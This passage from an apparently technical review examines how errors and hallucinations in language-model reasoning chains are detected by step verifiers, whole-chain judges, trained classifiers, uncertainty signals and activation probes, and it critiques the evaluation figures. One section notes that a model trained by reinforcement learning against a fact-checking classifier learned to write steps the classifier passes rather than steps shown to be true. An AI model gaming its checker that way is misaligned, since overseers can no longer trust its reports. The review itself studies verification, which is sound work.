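| PRO | 71% | 40% | 49% | 42% |

PRO located the most errors with three of the four models tested, but with those three it also accepted the fewest sound chains. With the fourth, DeepSeek-V3.2, the whole-chain judge located slightly more errors than PRO but rejected two thirds of the sound chains. Every method located the first error in fewer than half of the faulty chains.

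On grade-school mathematics, PRO and Graph of Verification both located 68% of first errors with Qwen2.5-32B. With forward checks alone, PRO located 56%. Adding the outgoing check and the splitting stage lowered this to 45%, and then adding the final choice among candidates raised it to 68%. That choice relies on a model that reads the full chain, which suggests that PRO's accuracy comes partly from whole-chain reading.

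### When the links are wrong

A verifier can reject a correct step because the step doesn't list every premise it uses. In one of Ling and colleagues' problems, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The chain correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, but the step listed only the second fact as a premise. The verifier rejected it because the 0.81 had no source. Ling and colleagues count the missing premise as a reasoning error, but for someone looking for false statements, the rejection is a false alarm.

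Missing links can also hide errors. If a film's date is 2002 in one step of a chain and 1975 in another, a verifier that checks each step only against its premises won't compare the two dates unless a link connects them. Even a good model will often miss at least one link. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of the premises. If it had a 96% chance of finding each link, independently of the others, it would have only a 29% chance of finding all the links in a 30-link chain.

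Mukherjee and colleagues consider an extra link harmless because the verifier still has what it needs to check the step. However, an extra link to a faulty step would make PARC mark a sound step as an accumulation error. Between 19% and 30% of the premises that Llama named were not in the reference set. These extra links seem to have had little effect in their tests, where replacing the models' links with the reference links changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

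Even when the links are correct, one wrong rejection can spread along them in PARC, as it did in *When the Chain Breaks*.

A graph also can't link to a premise that the chain doesn't state. If the model had written "There are 24 legs, so Mario needs 24 pairs", no step would state the false claim about pairs, and the verifier would have to infer it from the two numbers. In thinking traces, a link may also lead to a claim that the model has since retracted.

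## Judging the whole chain in one pass

A verifier that reads the complete chain in one pass can compare any statement with any other and with the question. It doesn't need links between steps, whereas a verifier that follows those links can fail when one is missing or wrong. However, the one-pass verifier gives a single verdict on the whole chain, which doesn't show where the error is. The verdict may also depend on something other than the truth of the statements, such as whether the final answer looks right.

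### Three kinds of whole-chain verifier

An outcome reward model reads the question and the complete chain and returns a score between 0 and 1. Developers train it on chains whose final answers they can compare with an answer key, so nobody has to read the steps. The label is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is the same as for a process reward model, but with a single term for each chain.

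The score therefore estimates the chance that the answer is right. As with repeated completion, training does little to make the model lower the score when a false statement, such as the invented AFP result, leaves the answer right.

The model can learn more from the Texas chain, where the false figure leads to the wrong state. But the label of 0 applies to the whole chain, including the nearly correct figure for California, so the model needs many other chains to learn which figure is false. It could also score well by judging only the final answer, and some detectors that read a language model's internal activity have the same weakness.

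An LLM judge gets a prompt containing instructions, the question and the chain. It needs no training on labelled chains. Whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as an error and what form the verdict takes.

A classifier can be trained on complete chains labeled by whether they contain an error, so a chain with a false statement counts as faulty even if its answer is right. These labels are harder to get than labels for whether the answer is right, because someone has to check every statement or insert errors into correct chains.

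| Verifier | Input | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | Question and chain | Whether the answer is right | Score from 0 to 1 |
| LLM judge | Instructions, question and chain | None for this task | Yes or no, a score, or a step number |
| Trained classifier | Question and chain | Whether the chain contains an error | True or false |

### Training a classifier on swapped names

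Jiao, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Trustworthy Reasoning*, trained such a classifier on planted errors as part of a system called RELIANCE. They took about 6,000 passages from Wikipedia and had DeepSeek-R1 turn each one into a question with a reasoning chain and an answer. A program found more than 46,000 names, dates and other entities in these chains and randomly replaced some of them with others of the same type. For example, one passage is about the English poet Adelaide Anne Procter (1825–1864), and the altered version gives her dates and description to the American film actor Gene Wilder.

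The researchers labelled every original chain true and every altered chain false, which gave 38,539 labelled chains. They then trained five small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to read a question and a chain and write "True" or "False". The best of them, Llama-3.2-3B, correctly classified 97.2% of 1,000 test chains.

However, the test set has 131 chains of one class and 869 of the other, so a classifier that always gave the majority label would score 86.9%. The larger class is presumably the altered chains, since the program made several altered versions of each original. On that reading, the published counts give these results:

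| | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "False" | 86.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompted | 43.4% | 39% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | 97.2% | 98.5% | 11.5% | 0.94 |

The trained classifier clearly learned to distinguish faulty chains from sound ones. But almost nine in ten of the test chains were faulty, which makes its flags look more reliable than they would be where faulty chains are less common. If only one chain in five were faulty and the classifier still flagged faulty and sound chains at the same rates, about a third of its flags would be wrong.

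Without training, none of the five models reached 86.9% with either of two prompts. Jiao and colleagues conclude that training is essential for this task, but they didn't test a large model as the judge.

The test may also be easier than it looks. Jiao and colleagues made sure the test chains didn't appear in the training data, but they don't mention keeping all versions of a chain on the same side of the split. If the classifier trained on the original chain about Procter, it might recognise an altered copy from memory.

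A larger doubt is whether swapped names resemble the errors that models make on their own. When QwQ-32B named the wrong director for *Slap Her... She's French*, it chose Jim Abrahams, who also directed comedies, and gave his real date of birth, so the rest of the chain was consistent with the mistake. A random swap is more likely to bring in someone from another field and leave the old dates in place, as when Gene Wilder replaced Procter. A classifier can catch such a swap by detecting that the new name doesn't fit the details around it, without knowing anything about Procter. If the question still contains her name, the classifier only needs to compare the two names.

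Some swaps must be harder to detect, such as replacing a date with a nearby one, but Jiao and colleagues give no results by type of entity. They also report no test on natural errors. GPT-4o did much worse on natural errors than on planted ones in the mathematics chains that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, so the classifier would probably score below 97.2% on ordinary chains.

### Using the classifier on single steps

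The best-known figures from RELIANCE come from a different use of the classifier, in which it labelled one segment of a chain at a time. Jiao and colleagues split each model's chain at blank lines and at words such as "First", "Next" and "Wait", gave the classifier each segment together with the question, and reported the share of segments it labelled true. By this measure, OpenAI's o1 scored 82.57%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 81.93% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 83.00%.

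Jiao and colleagues interpret these percentages as the factual accuracy of the models' reasoning steps, but they didn't test the classifier on steps with known labels. It had learned from complete chains, each with one label. A single segment contains much less text that could reveal a contradiction, and some segments, such as "Wait, let me check that", make no factual claim. Most of the training chains were false, so the classifier may also lean towards "False" when a segment gives it little evidence.

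Even if the error rates for whole chains carried over to single steps, the percentages would need correcting. With a false alarm rate of 11.5%, a model that wrote only true steps would score 88.5%, and o1's score of 82.57% would mean that about 93% of its steps were true.

The ranking is also odd in places. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 73.66%, while QwQ-32B scored 66.01%. Jiao and colleagues attribute the small model's result to its specialised training, but it is unlikely to know more facts than a model about 60 times its size. The score may partly reflect how a model phrases its steps.

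They then used the classifier to train four models by reinforcement learning. The reward combined the share of steps that the classifier passed, the similarity of the answer to a reference answer, and checks on format and length. Another Qwen model of the same small size rose from 42.2% to 92.1%, but reached only 43.5% without the fact-checking part of the reward. Because the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result, these figures show only that the model learned to write steps that the classifier passes.

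Some of those steps may be more cautious rather than more accurate. In one example, someone asks whether morphine can treat vomiting in a one-year-old. After training, the model wrote phrases such as "I'm not certain" and advised consulting a professional. That is much better than recommending morphine, but a classifier can't find "I'm not certain" medically false because it makes no medical claim.

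### Errors that no single step contains

The faulty version of the morphine chain wrongly treats the drug as a remedy for vomiting, which a step-level verifier with medical knowledge could catch. The chain also uses a rate of 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight and arrives at a dose of 0.22 mg. That dose would fit a child of 2.2 kg, which is lighter than most newborns. A verifier can catch this second error only by comparing the rate, the dose and the child's age.

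Checking every combination of statements separately would take a lot of compute, because a 100-step chain has 4,950 pairs of steps and 161,700 groups of three. A verifier that reads the whole chain in one pass can compare any of these statements, but it may not make the right comparison. And as in the Einstein example, finding that two statements conflict doesn't always show which one is false.

Every intermediate step can be true even if the chain answers the wrong question. Suppose the question is whether California or Texas covers the larger area, and the chain compares their populations and answers "California". A web search would support both population figures, and the comparison follows from them. The verifier has to read the question to find the error.

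A verifier that scores each step can't score a step that the chain leaves out. Suppose a patient has a bacterial throat infection and a penicillin allergy, and the chain is "Amoxicillin treats this infection. So the patient should take amoxicillin." The first sentence is true, but the chain leaves out the allergy, and amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. A verifier that checks the conclusion against the first sentence alone may accept it.

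### True statements in a misleading order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test in which each statement is supported but the text as a whole misleads. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and then she goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing with John first, so the outing seems to have caused the violence.

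The test uses 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each with its source text. GPT-4o mini split a summary into events in order of time, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new summary by adding one event at a time, with the instruction that each one happened after the text so far. The amount of shuffling sets the difficulty:

shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order / (n(n − 1)/2)

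Here n is the number of events. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives a degree of 0.1, which falls in the hardest group (0.05 to 0.15). The easiest group (0.80 to 0.90) is close to a complete reversal.

The table gives the percent chance that a method scores a correct summary above a misleading one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Method | Unit it checks | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
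|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Whole text | 61.1 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | Single fact | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |

FActScore did no better than guessing because it checks each fact separately, and each fact is supported. When the same model read the whole text, it scored only 14 points above guessing. The whole text contains the information needed to notice a false order, but these models made little use of it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

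An alternative to reading everything at once is to check single facts and then separately check the order of events, as Zheng, Lapata and Pan's method DoveScore does. It scored more than 8 points higher than the other methods that split the text, which puts it at about the level of the best whole-text judge or higher.

MontageLie measures attribution to a source, and its texts are stories, not reasoning chains. Statements in a reasoning chain usually follow the order of the argument, so shuffling them would often make the chain incoherent instead of misleading. But in some chains, a conclusion about cause depends on the order of events. For example, amoxicillin can have caused a patient's rash only if the patient took it before the rash appeared. A verifier that checked "the patient had a rash" and "the patient took amoxicillin" separately would accept both statements regardless of which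 event came first.

### Missing steps are hard for people and models

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people notice errors when they read a whole chain. GPT-4V wrote the original chains, each justifying a model's verdict on a moral situation presented in a picture and a short text. A second model and two people checked these chains for errors. The researchers then altered chains by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction, or adding a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. They showed each of 800 participants a picture, its text and a chain, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

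| Chain | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

About 60% of participants missed the omissions. Compared with clean chains, a missing step raised the rate of error reports by 24 percentage points, while a contradiction or an invented detail raised it by more than 50. Park and colleagues gave models the same task, and the models also detected contradictions and invented details with high accuracy but omissions much less reliably. Omissions were also the most common error that six models made in their own chains, where no errors had been planted.

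People who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the model more and to report fewer errors. Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", also lowered the share of errors that people reported, but it hardly changed their trust. Human checking may therefore be unreliable when a chain is fluent and the checker agrees with its conclusion.

Each participant answered only one yes-or-no question about errors, which Park and colleagues say measures spontaneous attention rather than thorough review. Some participants may also have noticed a gap but not considered it a "factual or logical error". Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so the percentages may not apply to chains about facts.

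In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) found a similar weakness in LLM judges that read mathematics solutions. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which people had marked every step correct, and removed between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle of each. Three judges rated how complete the remaining chain was, from 0 to 4. For comparison, GPT-4.1 rated the same chains while seeing the original solution and the removed steps.

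| Middle steps removed | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

All three judges were too generous at every level, and their average ratings were still above 3 when half of the middle steps were missing. They were also poor at telling which chains had larger gaps: their correlation with the reference ranking never exceeded 0.33, and for DeepSeek-V3.1 it was about zero when 10% of the steps were missing. Mittal and Arike think the judges take smooth text as evidence that it is complete. Because the reference ratings come from a model rather than people, it is less certain how much the judges overrated the chains than that they overrated them.

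### Noticing an error and finding it

In another test on the same 450 solutions, Mittal and Arike had a model rewrite one step so that it no longer followed from the steps before it. In one setting, the judge read the solution up to that step and decided whether the step followed. In the other, it read the whole solution and named the first faulty step, or reported that there was none. They also ran both settings on the unaltered solutions to measure false alarms.

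| Judge | One step: detected | One step: false alarms | Whole chain: flagged | Whole chain: false alarms | Whole chain: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The judges flagged an error in about nine in ten faulty solutions, but they identified the right step in only 56% to 68%. When they chose a wrong step, it tended to be too early. This fits their tendency to flag sound solutions, since a judge that stops at the first step that looks wrong will often stop before the planted error. In 2023, the older GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake, passing nearly every chain it checked.

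The false alarm rates for whole chains and single steps aren't directly comparable, because a judge has one chance to raise a false alarm on a single step and many on a whole chain. The solutions have a median of 13 steps. If o4-mini checked 13 sound steps one at a time, with independent verdicts and a false alarm rate of 10.4% on each, it would flag 76% of the sound solutions. In one pass, it flagged 40.4%. Its step verdicts would probably be correlated, so the real figure for step-by-step checking could be well below 76%, but the table doesn't show that reading the whole chain causes more false alarms.

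The single-step setting was also easier in that the judge knew which step to examine. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have pointed to real errors. Zeng and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 80% of PRM800K's labels are accurate, so a solution could contain an error even if people approved every step.

These were planted errors of logic in mathematics, not false statements about the world. Mittal and Arike left the steps after the altered one unchanged, so the error often conflicted with them, as a swapped name would. When o4-mini judged single steps, the altered steps it missed had, on average, a lower share of mathematical symbols than those it caught. Chains about facts consist mainly of words, so their errors may be harder to notice, but this test can't confirm that.

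### Having a strong model mark every error

Some researchers now have a strong model read a complete thinking trace and mark each error in one pass. In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in this way to find out which errors determine whether a trace ends in the right answer.

Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond and 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, four times per question. Astra read each reasoning trace that had ended in a wrong answer. It was given the question but not the right answer, and was instructed to quote each faulty passage exactly, write a minimal correction, and skip mistakes that the model had corrected itself. A program checked that the quotations appeared in the trace. Astra marked 3,197 errors, or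 about 4.5 per wrong answer. These include errors of fact, logic and calculation, and there are no separate results for factual errors.

To check these marks, Li, Song and colleagues gave another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a random sample of 48, with 12 from each combination of model and question set. Sol confirmed 42, or 87.5%, which becomes 90% after weighting for the size of the four groups. The sample is small, so the unweighted share could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 94%. Sol also accepted 33 of the 42 corrections that went with the confirmed errors.

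An audit by a model measures how often the model agrees with the marks. That agreement is weaker evidence that the marks are correct if the model often accepts wrong ones. Suppose Sol confirms 95% of the correct marks and 90% of all marks.

| Wrong marks that the auditor accepts | Marks that are really correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 80% | 67% |

Nobody measured the figures in the left column. They could be too high, because models from one developer may share gaps in their knowledge, and an auditor may tend to agree when a passage is already marked as wrong. If both models treated the same false statement about a chemical reaction as true, Sol would confirm a mark on a true step. Experts could estimate how often this happens by judging the same 48 passages.

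The audit also covered only the passages that Astra had marked, so it gives an estimate of precision but no detection rate. It gives no false alarm rate for sound traces either, because every trace had a wrong answer and the prompt stated this. That rate matters because it can be high. Mittal and Arike's judges flagged 40% to 55% of the solutions in which people had approved every step. Those judges are older and weaker than Astra, but the audit doesn't measure how much better Astra is.

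Li, Song and colleagues also ran a test that depends less on a model's judgment. They cut each trace just before a marked error and had the original model continue with or without Astra's correction. They left out corrections that revealed the final answer. Across the 2,478 positions with usable results, the model answered correctly 5.9% of the time without the correction and 9.7% of the time with it.

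This suggests that at least some of the marked passages contained real errors that affected the answer. A correction that didn't improve the answer doesn't prove the mark was wrong, because the model could make further mistakes afterwards, especially on hard questions. A correction could also improve the answer by supplying a useful fact, even if the passage it replaced was true.

The researchers also turned each marked error into a short separate question and put it four times to the model that had made the error. The model failed at least half of the attempts in only 15.6% of cases. If the marks are mostly right, most of these errors were slips on points the model could usually get right when asked about them alone.

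## Using the model's own uncertainty and internal activity

If a model invents a date, it will often write a different one on the next attempt. Many detectors use signs of uncertainty like this, either in the model's output or in the numbers it computes as it writes, so they need no documents or search engine. Researchers in this area call a false or unsupported statement a "hallucination". Most test whether a detector can predict a wrong final answer, and only some score individual steps.

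### Four kinds of signal

The simplest signal is how much a model's responses agree when it answers the same question several times. A program measures how similar the answers or chains are, which usually gives one score per question.

Token uncertainty can be measured from a single chain. Before a model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for each token that could come next. A detector can measure uncertainty by averaging the negative logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities over a step, a chain or an answer. In "he was born on February 25, 1940", a low probability for "1940" may mean the model is unsure of the year, but a low probability for "born" may only mean other wordings were just as good.

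Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Adding up the weights for the tokens in a step shows how much the answer draws on that step.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden activations, the numbers passed between its layers. The probe usually learns from labelled examples which patterns accompany errors.

| Signal | What it requires | What it scores |
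|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Several samples | Usually the answer or the whole chain |
| Token uncertainty | Token probabilities | A step, a chain or an answer |
| Attention | Access to the model's internals | Usually each step |
| Probe | Access to the model's internals | A step, the chain so far or the answer, depending on its training |

The usual measure of success here is AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

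### Comparing several chains

Several reasoning chains can reach the same wrong answer. Xu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, give the example of a question about the nationality of the actor who played a Russian hostage taker in *Hostage for a Day*. Four of GPT-4's five chains ended in "American" and one in the correct answer, "Canadian". A detector that only counts answers would accept the majority answer, but the chains contained conflicting information about who the actor was.

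Their benchmark, R2PE, has about 38,300 questions and claims with five chains each. Their detector computes

score = (answer agreement + chain agreement) / 2

and predicts a wrong answer if the score is below 0. (The threshold is higher for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.) Both parts run from −1 to 1. If k of the five chains give the majority answer, answer agreement is 2(k − 2.5)/5, which is 0.6 for four out of five.

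To measure chain agreement, the detector compares the chains in pairs. It matches each sentence in one chain with the sentence in the other that supports it best, and scores the match by the probability of support minus the probability of contradiction. The pair's score is the lowest of these, and chain agreement is the average score over all pairs. In the GPT-4 example, chain agreement must have been below −0.6, because the detector correctly predicted that the answer was wrong.

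This raised F1 for detecting wrong answers by an average of 5.1 points compared with counting answers, with gains of 9.8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4.2 on grade-school mathematics. All the models predate 2025.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, adapted the idea to thinking traces. Their method, RACE, takes one main output and five further samples. A small model, trained for this purpose, condenses each trace to the steps needed for its answer. RACE then adds up four scores, each of which is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong:

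- Chain disagreement is the probability that the sampled chains contradict the steps of the main chain.
- Answer disagreement is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each group of similar answers, adjusted for how similar the answers in the group are.
- Poor fit is the uncertainty of a model about the sampled answers when it has the main chain as context.
- Discarded material is the share of names and other entities in the full trace that are missing from the condensed one.

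The formula for chain disagreement is

Σ w_j × (average probability that a sampled chain contradicts step j)

where the weight w_j depends on how much attention the answer pays to step j. Suppose the main chain for the film question has two steps: that Jim Abrahams directed the film, with a weight of 0.6, and that he was born in 1940, with a weight of 0.4. If three of the five samples name another director and none dispute his birth year, chain disagreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36. If all five samples name Abrahams, it is 0.

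The table gives AUC for QwQ-32B on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Scores used | AUC |
|---|---|
| All four | 81.0 |
| Chain disagreement only | 79.5 |
| Answer disagreement only | 78.2 |
| Poor fit only | 69.4 |
| Discarded material only | 57.4 |
| Chain disagreement, with uncondensed traces | 66.3 |

Condensing the traces made a much bigger difference than adding the other three scores. With QwQ-32B, RACE beat the best earlier method by 2 to 4 points on three datasets, but on SQuAD it scored 77.4 against 80.3 for a method that only compares answers. In a timing test with a smaller model, RACE took 49% longer than writing a single response, compared with 41% longer for comparing only the answers.

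Wang, Su and colleagues had a Qwen model label the data by comparing each final answer with a reference answer. RACE compares the chains step by step, but the individual steps weren't labelled, so these results don't show whether it identifies the false steps.

### Scoring the step and the chain so far

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains two probes that work while the model is writing. The first estimates whether the current sentence introduces something false or unsupported, and the second estimates whether the chain so far has gone wrong. In the film chain, both should give a high score to the sentence naming Abrahams as the director. If the next sentence gave his real date of birth, the first probe's score should be low, but the second's should stay high because the chain would still be about the wrong person.

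Both probes read a weighted average of the activations for the sentence's tokens. The last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first, because later tokens carry more information about the sentence as a whole. Training fits each probe to its own labels, and the chain probe also has a penalty:

penalty = max(0, s − c)² × s²

Let s be the step score and c the chain score. When c is 0.3, the penalty is 0.29 if s is 0.9 but only 0.0016 if s is 0.4. The penalty therefore pushes the chain score up when the step score strongly signals an error, and has little effect when the signal is weak. It is zero whenever c is higher than s, so the chain score can stay high after a sound step or fall if the model recovers.

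The data contain more than 10,000 traces and 200,000 steps, from questions that draw on MuSiQue and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly logical and language tasks. Claude 4.5 assigned both kinds of label, guided by whether the final answer was right. Lu and colleagues then removed traces whose labels broke rules on how a chain can change and end, and people checked a sample. Because the labels are tied to the final answer, at least the chain probe may miss false statements that leave the answer right, as outcome reward models may.

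| Model that wrote the traces | Faulty steps | Step AUC | Step F1 | Chain-so-far AUC | AUC at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 87.8 | 72.4 | 87.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 86.7 | 69.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13.7% | 93.3 | 67.3 | 88.0 | 92.2 |

At the end of the trace, the chain probe gave the right verdict for 78.0% of Llama's traces. But 73.5% of Llama's answers were wrong, so if the test traces had the same share of wrong answers, a detector that always predicted a wrong answer would have done almost as well. The probe's advantage over such a detector was much larger for the DeepSeek model, where it gave the right verdict for 87.5% of traces and about half of the answers were wrong.

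Early errors were the hardest to detect. The step probes found about a third of the faulty steps in the first third of Llama's traces, compared with over 80% in the last third. This makes the probes less useful for stopping a chain at its first error. The method adds almost no computation, but it needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't provide when they offer a model only through an API.

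### Attention and depth of processing

Researchers can convert the activations at each late layer of a model into a prediction for the next token. In *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the differences between these predictions as a measure of how deeply the model processes a step. If the probability of "Texas" stays at 90% across several late layers, the score is low, which they interpret as shallow pattern-matching. If the probability rises from 40% to 90%, the score is higher.

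Faulty traces showed two patterns. The depth of processing fluctuated in the early steps, and the model later returned to an earlier step that was wrong. The RHD detector looks for these patterns by taking a signal for each step and using how it changes along the trace. A false fact that the model recalls easily could look the same as a true one by this measure, since neither requires much processing.

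*RFS-Guard* (Liu, Zhouhua and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how closely the attention between steps follows the similarity of their activations. A high score between the reasoning and the answer means that the answer draws mainly on steps that resemble it. In the Texas chain, this would happen if the answer "Texas" drew heavily on "Texas has a bigger population" and little on the two population figures. Liu and colleagues found that errors were more likely when this score was high. They suggest that the model is then confirming its own conclusion without checking the evidence for it.

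Both papers report better results than earlier detectors, but RHD did poorly when other researchers ran it. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026), both from one research group, compare RHD with the group's own detectors. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, RHD's AUC ranged from 50.5 to 65.2. The group had less reason to tune RHD than its own detectors, and the group's reruns can vary a lot. On TruthfulQA with Qwen3-8B, RACE scored 67.6 in one paper and 80.8 in the other.

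### When more of the chain makes detection harder

Much of the extra text in a longer chain may not help a detector. Zhang, Guo and colleagues applied probes to the same answers from Qwen3-8B with and without the preceding thinking trace. At some layers, including the trace made the probes worse at detecting wrong answers. The researchers think this happens because traces vary in wording and style, and a probe can learn those features instead of signs of a wrong answer.

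ARS uses the trace to test how stable the answer is. During training, it adds small random changes to the activations at the end of the trace and has the model answer again. It repeats this six times per question and records which answers match the original. A small network then learns to transform the activations so that matching answers are close together and the others are further apart. This requires no labels for whether an answer is true. On TruthfulQA, ARS raised the AUC of a probe trained with labels from 78.7 to 83.7, and that of Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a probe trained without labels, from 66.9 to 86.6.

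Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues identify two kinds of step that make detection harder: irrelevant steps and steps whose content a later step repeats. They score each step by

attention score = sum of the attention weights from the answer's last token to the step's tokens

In traces for competition mathematics, informative steps scored 0.0065 on average, repeated ones 0.0033 and irrelevant ones 0.0021. A small network learns from these scores to place informative steps close together. For a new trace, the system removes the steps that lie furthest from the others and passes the rest to an ordinary detector.

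The next table gives AUC for Qwen3-8B before and after this filtering. Perplexity measures token uncertainty, and the last row uses the model's stated certainty.

| Detector | TruthfulQA, full trace | TruthfulQA, filtered | Multi-step factual questions, full trace | Multi-step factual questions, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 68.6 | 87.3 | 58.2 | 73.4 |
| Probe trained with labels | 80.4 | 86.4 | 77.8 | 82.9 |
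| Perplexity | 58.2 | 63.5 | 52.8 | 65.8 |
| Stated certainty | 50.4 | 61.1 | 63.8 | 69.5 |

On TruthfulQA, the labelled probe did best when the system removed 70% of the steps. Choosing steps at random lowered its score to 74.6, so the gain depended on which steps the system removed, not just on the shorter trace.

However, a filter that helps predict wrong answers can remove the statements that a factual check should find. In the medical chain, for example, the right diagnosis hardly depends on the invented AFP result, so the model may attend little to that step when it generates the answer, and the filter might delete it.

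### Changing the answer but not the reasoning

A detector can read a whole chain and still get most of its information from the last line. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in two ways. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one in a standard format, and REMOVE deletes the steps that state the answer.

For the Texas chain, FORCE would change "The answer is Texas" to "The answer is California", and REMOVE would delete the line. The false population figure stays in both versions, and both keep their original label, "wrong". A detector that relies on the reasoning should still separate such chains from those that originally had the right answer.

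They tested eight detectors on five models and four benchmarks, with ten samples for each question. The benchmarks cover tracking objects as people swap them, graduate-level science, competition mathematics and claims about cause and effect. The table gives each detector's average AUC over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Detector | What it mainly uses | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
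| EMR | Identical answers | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| NSN | Answers with the same meaning | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| SEU | Similarity of the samples' meaning | 52.6 | 57.4 |
| RACE | Four scores on chains and answers | 53.1 | 59.7 |
| NCP | Absence of contradictions | 54.6 | 54.8 |
| NCS | Similarity of the samples' meaning | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| BSC | Word-by-word similarity | 57.2 | 56.3 |
| TRACT | Hedging, step length and shared vocabulary | 67.2 | 68.0 |

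Zollicoffer and colleagues' method, TRACT, averaged 69.6 on the original chains and lost 2.4 points under FORCE and 1.6 under REMOVE. The paper plots the other detectors' original scores but doesn't list them. Under FORCE, EMR and NSN did no better than chance, with an AUC of exactly 50 in every combination. This was unavoidable because they compare answers, and FORCE makes all the answers the same.

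The result for RACE matters more, because its designers present it as a way to evaluate reasoning as well as answers. Its AUC averaged only 53.1. FORCE makes the answer-disagreement score useless, but the chain-disagreement score should still work, and the poor-fit score might even improve, since the correct answer should fit a sound chain better than a faulty one. RACE's results also varied widely. With Gemma-3-27B, it scored 76.2 under FORCE and 54.7 under REMOVE on object tracking, but 24.3 under FORCE and 59.0 under REMOVE on the science questions. An AUC of 24.3 means it usually rated the faulty chains as safer than the sound ones.

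In another test, Zollicoffer and colleagues revealed each chain one step at a time and recorded when the scores changed. The EMR and RACE scores changed most when the final answer appeared. A good AUC on ordinary chains is therefore weak evidence that a detector is evaluating the reasoning.

TRACT's stability also has limits. It deletes answer announcements before computing its features, so REMOVE should hardly affect it, but on mathematics with GPT-OSS-120B its score fell from 81.3 to 69.4 under FORCE and 69.7 under REMOVE. TRACT doesn't check whether any statement is true. Its features include how often questions appear in a chain and whether hedging increases towards the end, so a chain that states without hedging that Texas has 39.53 million people could easily look safe. Zollicoffer and colleagues likewise note that passing the two tests doesn't prove that a detector verifies the steps.

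Comparing answers is reasonable if the aim is only to predict whether the answer is right. On ordinary chains from Amazon's Nova Pro, combining TRACT with EMR raised the average AUC from 59.1 to 79.1. But that gain comes from comparing answers, which doesn't help find a false step in a chain whose answer is right.

### Probes for facts and text checks for logic

It may make sense to use probes to check facts and text checks to check logic. A false date looks just like a true one in the text, but the model's internal activity may differ between recalling a stored date and guessing one. A logical error can be visible in the text, because the step can be compared with its premises.

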